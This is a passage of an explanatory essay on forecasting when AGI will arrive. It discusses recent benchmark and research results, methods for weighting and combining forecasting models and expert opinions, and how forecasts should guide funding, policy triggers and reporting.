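Since the exchange, models have been tested on much harder tasks involving novelty. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small games without instructions. The system has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then win. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people, who can solve all the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026.

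By 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees and remembers. The Standard harness is the same for every company, so it gives the fair comparison between models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

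People had also argued about this earlier, in the comments on the 2025 exchange, where one skeptic dismissed Gemini's victory in a Pokémon game because its developers had adjusted the harness as it played. For the question of AGI, a good general-purpose harness seems legitimate, since people also use notes. But if engineers have to design the right kind of memory for each sort of task, they are supplying part of the ability that the test is meant to measure. Still, either score is high enough to show that systems based on language models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

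The launch score supports the skeptics more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but a preview version scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The later improvement could mean that newer models are better at learning in general, or that developers trained them on similar games once they knew the format. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### New mathematics and unpublished research

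Demski reported in 2025 that when he asked models to prove new theorems, their proofs looked plausible but contained a basic logical error, usually assuming the conclusion. Newer models made the same errors in ways that were harder to spot. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so those proofs can't contain a hidden error of this kind.

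The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, and a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The total doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. Still, anyone who expected language models to remain unable to prove new theorems was wrong.

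Benson-Tilsen's predictions were more careful. He listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up by themselves with many mathematical *concepts* as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science by themselves
- match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data

The manuscripts don't clearly refute the first prediction, because a model can prove a new theorem with existing concepts. To refute it, mathematicians would have to find new concepts in the proofs and consider them worth using elsewhere, which takes time. The third prediction still stands. It includes a number, but Benson-Tilsen weakened the prediction by adding that he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times.

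The best direct test of the second prediction is a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

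This fits Benson-Tilsen's view, but two papers are a very small sample. Agents that succeed half the time would fail on both papers a quarter of the time. The original authors may also judge more strictly than other reviewers because they have already settled on their own approach.

Both sides would also have predicted success in checkable mathematics and failure in open-ended research. Demski expected current methods to keep succeeding as far as we can test the answers. Benson-Tilsen expected rapid progress on short tasks with clear feedback. So this evidence hardly changes the odds between these two views, although it does refute cruder claims about what language models can't do.

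### A milestone with two readings

A commenter on the exchange thought Benson-Tilsen should have focused on agency, the ability to get things done over a long period. In 2025 Claude had run a small vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would have. Asked what would change their mind, the commenter said they would raise their credence in short timelines to at least 75% if agents could competently do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours.

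METR's 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview meets that standard, but the horizon of about two hours on OpenAI's own research tasks doesn't. The commenter didn't say which tasks count as realistic, so it's unclear whether the milestone has passed. The prediction was still one of the more precise in the debate. Marcus's claim that scaling "would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't" can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives, so the fact that it hasn't been proved wrong yet is very weak evidence for it.

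The word "realistic" hides a disagreement about the gap between clean and messy work. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* counts this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it are still rather odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

### Observations that would separate the two views

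It is hard to test whether more scale is enough, because developers usually change their methods and increase compute at the same time. A cleaner test would train small and large models in the same way and compare them on problems that need new ideas. These observations would be more likely on one view than on the other:

| Observation | If more scale is enough | If an idea is missing |
|---|---|---|
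| Scores on a new kind of test before anyone can train for it | Rise with model size | Stay low at every size, and rise only after targeted training |
| Agents' answers to unpublished research questions | Reviewers accept more of them as models grow | The engineering improves, but reviewers still reject the answers |
| Models trained only on text from before a major discovery | Larger ones come closer to the discovery | None gets close, whatever its size |
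| Agents that work for months without new human input | Keep developing new methods and concepts | Level off once they have combined what they already know |

Some of these tests would require few resources. Reviewers who didn't know which answers came from AI could judge agents' work on 20 unpublished questions. By checking whether they had accepted at least five, they could distinguish an acceptance rate of 10% from one of 40%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. Repeating this with each generation of models would show whether the rate was rising. The test with older text is harder because far less text survives from before most major discoveries than developers now use for training.

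Even clear evidence that an idea was missing wouldn't show how hard it is to find. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to more than 60% in six months, so near-total failure on a test can be short-lived. People who think the missing idea is deep should expect that, for several years, models will keep failing some test that ordinary people pass easily, despite direct efforts to fix the failure. Naming that test now would make their view much easier to check.

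## Combining estimates into one distribution and acting on it

Trends in time horizons suggest that AGI could arrive within a few years. Arguments about missing ideas suggest that it could take decades, and 70 years of failed attempts suggest only a small chance of success in any one decade. None of these estimates is reliable enough to use alone, but a forecaster can combine them by weighting each by how likely it is to be right.

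### Weighting the models

Suppose a forecaster has k models, and model i gives a probability Fᵢ(t) that AGI arrives by the end of year t. The forecaster gives each model a weight wᵢ, which is the credence that this model is roughly right, and reserves a weight w₀ for the possibility that none of them is. The weights add up to 1, and the combined probability is:

F(t) = w₀F₀(t) + w₁F₁(t) + … + wₖFₖ(t)

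F₀ is what the forecaster would believe if all the models were wrong. A prior based on how long the search has lasted is one reasonable choice. Here is an invented example with two models:

| View | Weight | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling leads to AGI | 0.5 | 10% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| AGI needs new ideas | 0.3 | 2% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 85% |
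| Neither model is right | 0.2 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| Combined | 1 | 6% | 19% | 40% | 57% | 77% |

The combined probability for 2035 is 0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 40%. The combined median is around 2041, between the scaling model's median of about 2032 and the other model's, which is after 2045.

If the forecaster moves 0.2 of weight from the first model to the second, the probability for 2035 falls from 40% to 29%, even though neither model has changed. Months of work that raised the scaling model's figure from 70% to 75% would add only 2.5 points. The answer therefore depends heavily on the weights, which forecasters usually explain least.

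Evidence about scaling can change the weights as well as the models. By Bayes' theorem, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of what happened under that model, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the forecaster is considering whether OpenAI's agents will reach an 80% horizon of one hour on the company's own research tasks by the end of 2027, up from about 16 minutes in October 2026. She gives this an 80% chance if scaling leads to AGI, 30% if AGI needs new ideas, and 40% if neither model is right.

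If the agents succeed, the products are 0.40, 0.09 and 0.08. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14, and the probability of AGI by 2035 rises to 52%. If the agents fail, the weights become 0.23, 0.49 and 0.28, and the probability falls to 24%. The 40% is the hardest of the three inputs to justify, because someone who believes only that the other models are wrong has little basis for any specific prediction.

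### Models that share an assumption

Giving every model equal weight can put far too much weight on an assumption that several of them share. Suppose three models extrapolate METR's time horizons, Epoch's capability index and a mixture of the two, and each gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2035. A fourth, which assumes that AGI needs new ideas, gives 15%. With equal weights, the combined figure is 56%. But the first three all assume that benchmark scores track the abilities that AGI requires. A forecaster who is only 50% sure of that should divide a weight of 0.5 among those three and give the other 0.5 to the fourth, which lowers the combined figure to about 43%.

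This is also a reason to be cautious about the agreement between surveys, markets and models, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a stronger signal. They acknowledge that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

The same problem arises when combining people's opinions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. If each has independent evidence and no gaps in their knowledge, the combined probability is 4.2%, lower than either expert's own. It is lower because the calculation starts from even odds, so each expert's low figure counts as separate evidence against a catastrophe. Multiplying the experts' odds, 15/85 × 20/80, gives combined odds of about 0.044, which is equivalent to a probability of 4.2%.

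If the experts have instead read the same articles, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, a kind of averaging that gives about 17% here. If both experts had started from a 10% probability and then seen independent evidence, their figures would be evidence *for* a catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 28%. The same two opinions can therefore justify 4%, 17% or 28%, depending on the experts' starting probabilities and whether their evidence was independent.

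*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a rule called *upco*, which multiplies odds in the same way and in effect adds another person's evidence to your own. If two forecasters each give AGI by 2035 a 70% chance, the rule combines their estimates into 84%. That would be right if one had studied chip supply and the other how models learn. If both had mainly read METR's reports, the rule would count those reports twice, and 70% would be a better answer.

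### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters list everything that has to happen before AGI can arrive and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which considers AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. This definition excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive for most uses, so the estimate is not a forecast of AGI in the ordinary sense.

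Their first five steps are suitable algorithms (60%), AI that learns faster than people do (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and a huge expansion of chip and power production (46%). The chance of achieving all five is about 1%. The other five steps are avoiding derailment by regulation, war, pandemics, economic depression, and problems caused by AI itself. The chance of avoiding all of these is about 38%, which brings the overall probability down to 0.4%.

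A common objection is that the steps are correlated, so their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each probability already assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Their estimate for chip production would be far below 46% without that assumption. The reply is a good one, because conditional probabilities like these can always be multiplied. It is harder to imagine properly what the world would be like if all the earlier steps had succeeded.

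One critic found an estimate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders probably hadn't conditioned on the earlier steps succeeding. They put the chance of derailment by war at 30%, largely because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. But if the world had already expanded chip production enormously, it would probably depend much less on Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that their figure might be too high. Small errors compound quickly over ten steps. A combined probability of 0.4% corresponds to an average of about 58% per step. If the right average were 75%, the combined probability would be 5.6%, 14 times as high.

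The estimate also leaves out other routes to transformative AGI. The critic listed three developments that could put delayed AI progress back on track: an international race, an expensive superhuman AI that makes the missing discoveries, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of doing this, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The critic conceded that getting back on track might be harder than being derailed, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such scenarios gives much higher estimates. In another comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader objected that automated research could itself solve the problem of automating physical work, so robots need not be a separate obstacle.

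Listing the steps is still useful because forecasters must then say which one they doubt. But multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of only one route to AGI, not of AGI overall. The earlier calculation with the five premises of the scaling argument accounted for other routes by including a 10% chance of AGI by 2040 for the cases in which a premise fails.

### The spread inside one model

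Most published models give a range of dates that covers only part of the uncertainty. In the invented example, the scaling model has an 80% interval from 2028 to 2045. This covers uncertainty about the model's inputs, such as growth rates, but assumes that scaling leads to AGI. The combined distribution reaches 10% in 2029 and only 77% by 2100, so its 80% interval extends past 2100.

More data about growth rates would narrow the first interval but have little effect on the second. Narrowing the second would require evidence about whether the model is right, such as the OpenAI result in the example above. A forecaster who reports only the model's own interval can therefore seem to grow more certain about AGI every year while learning only about compute.

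### Ord's case for breadth

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. Someone who gives a narrow range of dates must think that peers who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, when they should be expected to do so about half the time. He adds that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

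Ord uses the example of forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but each distribution had a long tail of late dates, and the three overlapped a lot. Ord thinks simply mixing them would be a reasonable approach. He also cites Epoch's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

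This is a strong case against confident dates but weaker support for Ord's particular median. Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026 was also broad, but its median was 2030. One person who replied to Ord agreed that distributions should be wide but still gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years.

Ord's argument for mixing in other people's forecasts can raise a forecaster's probability of early arrival as well as lower it. Ord wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, after which the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% probability that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If a forecaster had put this at 5%, giving a weight of 0.3 to the middle of the group's range, 50%, would raise it to 18.5%.

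Another reply to the Forethought essay objects that Ord treats several different events as one. His examples of the threshold include a possible takeover, a doubled rate of progress, and AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable. These could happen years apart, so they need separate distributions. Ord answered that he doesn't know of a sharper definition that would be as useful for planning. A precise target such as replacing 99% of remote jobs could depend on the last 1%, which might stay with people for legal reasons. His choice is reasonable, but it means some of the width in his distribution comes from the definition and wouldn't shrink with better evidence about AI.

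### When peers disagree

Ord's argument depends on experts being peers. Croce explains in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that peers have roughly equal access to the evidence and comparable intellectual resources. On the *equal weight view*, someone who discovers that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. This seems right when two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. Neither has any reason to trust their own eyes more than the other's, so both should suspend judgment.

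Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects this as a general rule because it ignores the evidence the two people disagree about. If one has judged that evidence correctly and the other hasn't, they aren't in the same position, even if they are usually equally reliable. He thinks they should base their beliefs on both the original evidence and the fact that they disagree.

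Kelly is probably right, but his view is hard to apply to AGI. Both sides think they have judged the evidence correctly, and they can't check the answer before the event. A forecaster who can point to a specific mistake in the other person's reasoning, such as counting the same gain in computing twice, has good reason to give that person's estimate less weight. Merely feeling that one has understood the evidence better is a much weaker reason, since the other person probably feels the same way.

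Whether disagreement should widen your distribution depends on how much probability you had already given to the other view. Suppose your 80% interval for AGI runs from 2028 to 2034, and a peer with the same evidence has a median of 2050. You had given only about a 10% chance to AGI arriving after 2034, so unless you can find your peer's mistake, your range is too narrow. If your interval had run from 2028 to 2070, you would already have considered 2050 quite possible, so you might move your median but would have little reason to widen the range.

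Estimates from people with better evidence should get more weight. METR's staff, for example, saw material about Anthropic that outsiders can't see, so they have better evidence about how fast AI research is going. Suppose an outsider gives AGI by 2035 a 15% chance and someone who saw the material gives it 70%. Equal weights would give about 43%, while a weight of 0.7 on the better-informed person would give about 54%. A weight of 1 would be too much, because the hidden evidence is about how much AI speeds up research at one company, and the two people may disagree mainly about whether faster research leads to AGI.

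### Preparing for several dates

Ord warns against two ways of misusing a broad distribution. Officials may pick whichever credible date they like best, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt because experts also consider no eruption credible. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until AGI has nearly arrived. He recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then.

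He thinks governments do too little of this. People who already work on the risks of AI may do too much, because they neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the project's expected value by only 20%.

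Some people argue that early scenarios deserve most of the effort, even if they are less likely, because action makes more difference in them. The value of preparing for a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by its *leverage*, the difference a given effort makes if the scenario comes true. If early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival has an 80% chance, preparing for early arrival is the better choice only if its leverage is more than four times that of late arrival.

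Work on scenarios where AGI arrives early probably has more leverage, because few people are working on the problem now, the risks are probably greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Someone who prepares for early arrival can also change plans if AGI comes later than expected, but someone who prepares for late arrival can't do so if it comes early.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to focus on scenarios where AGI arrives later. In those scenarios, people who want to make it go well have longer to build up money, staff and understanding. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between 2.6 and 9 in a decade. Some work for later scenarios, such as founding a research field, also has to start now.

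Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

It concludes that work to prevent takeover probably has the most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, with researchers best placed toward the early end of that range and funders toward the late end. If AGI is more than 10 years away, work on improving the future in other ways probably has the most leverage.

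Forethought admits that these are rough judgments. Its estimate that the future is worth less in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one depends mainly on the prediction that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will have more influence by then. Someone who doubts that prediction should give late arrival more weight. But the basic distinction is sound, so two people with the same credences can reasonably work on different problems.

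### When the exact credence matters

Suppose a funder must choose between research now, which brings one unit of benefit no matter when AGI arrives, and a long training program, which brings r units if AGI arrives after 2035 and nothing if it arrives earlier. If p is the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2035, the program's expected benefit is r(1 − p), so the funder should choose it when p is below 1 − 1/r.

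If r is 1.5, the threshold is 33%, and the weights are worth arguing about because they can change the decision. With the original weights in the invented example, p is 40% and the program is worth 0.9 units, so the funder should pay for research now. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the first model to the second lowers p to 29% and raises the program's value to about 1.07 units, so the funder should choose the program instead.

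If r is 3, the threshold is 67% and the program is the better choice under both sets of weights, so the funder can decide without settling whether scaling leads to AGI. Ord thinks cases like this are common because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best project takes five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AGI arrives first.

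### Robust plans and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments start with measures that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so that plans depend less on the probability assigned to each arrival date. These measures include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking how capabilities change, and setting up forums where countries can coordinate.

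Other policies make sense only if AGI arrives early, such as strict safety rules in the near term, or only if it arrives late, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs. For these, Sarma and colleagues want governments to state when they assume AGI will arrive and to name observations that would make them reconsider. They suggest two: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

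They also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that people expected to remain hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what it means when AI crosses it. Their own triggers are therefore best understood as commitments to hold a review.

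Even a review needs a clearer trigger than these, one that specifies the tasks and the success rate. Starting from METR's 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks (80 hours) around December 2026 if it doubles every 89 days, and in August 2027 if it doubles every 196 days. At the same rates, the 80% horizon would reach 80 hours in July 2027 or late 2028. Reaching it on a company's own projects could take much longer. If the tasks and success rate aren't specified, officials could argue for two years about whether the trigger has been met.

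The kind of evidence should also fit the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should be based on what AI systems can do before release, while help for workers can be based on visible changes in jobs and wages. But governments need years to build systems for retraining and unemployment insurance, so a government that waited for labor statistics would act too late if AI replaced workers suddenly.

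Robust planning still needs probabilities. Budgets are limited, so someone has to decide how much testing capacity to buy and which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for. Sarma and colleagues accept that preparing too much has drawbacks, such as rules that favor large companies over new ones, and that the fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. A rough probability estimate is the obvious way to limit that spending.

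### Reporting a forecast

A useful report gives readers enough information to disagree with a particular part of the forecast. For the invented example, it could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The first AI system, released or not, that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people |
| Conditions | No deliberate slowdown by governments or companies |
| Distribution | 40% by the end of 2035; median around 2041; 80% interval from 2029 to beyond 2100 |
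| Weights | 0.5 on scaling leading to AGI, 0.3 on AGI needing new ideas, 0.2 on neither model |
| What would change it | 52% by 2035 if OpenAI's agents reach a one-hour horizon at 80% success on its own research tasks by the end of 2027; 24% if they don't |

Readers can see from the weights how much of the forecast comes from ignorance, which they can't see from a single probability. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. Someone who has seen all six faces and counted two stars would give the same answer. You should both accept the same bets on the next roll, but only you would gain anything by paying to look at another face. A government deciding whether to fund more research on AI forecasting needs to know which of these positions the forecaster is in.

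The conditions matter because forecasts can affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a target that chip companies worked to meet. Forecasts of early AGI could similarly attract investment that speeds up its arrival, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Policymakers would learn more from two forecasts, one with a given policy and one without it, than from a single forecast that doesn't specify the policy.

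Most people won't read a table, so Ord has suggested telling general audiences that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is much better than giving a single year, but it leaves out the chance of a long wait, which is substantial in his own distribution.

Forecasters should also say whether they have already adjusted their numbers toward other people's. If ten forecasters each move toward the group's average before publishing, their agreement will look like ten pieces of evidence, even though much of it is the same opinion repeated. To avoid this double counting, the person who gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years usually reports the number they had before making most of that adjustment.
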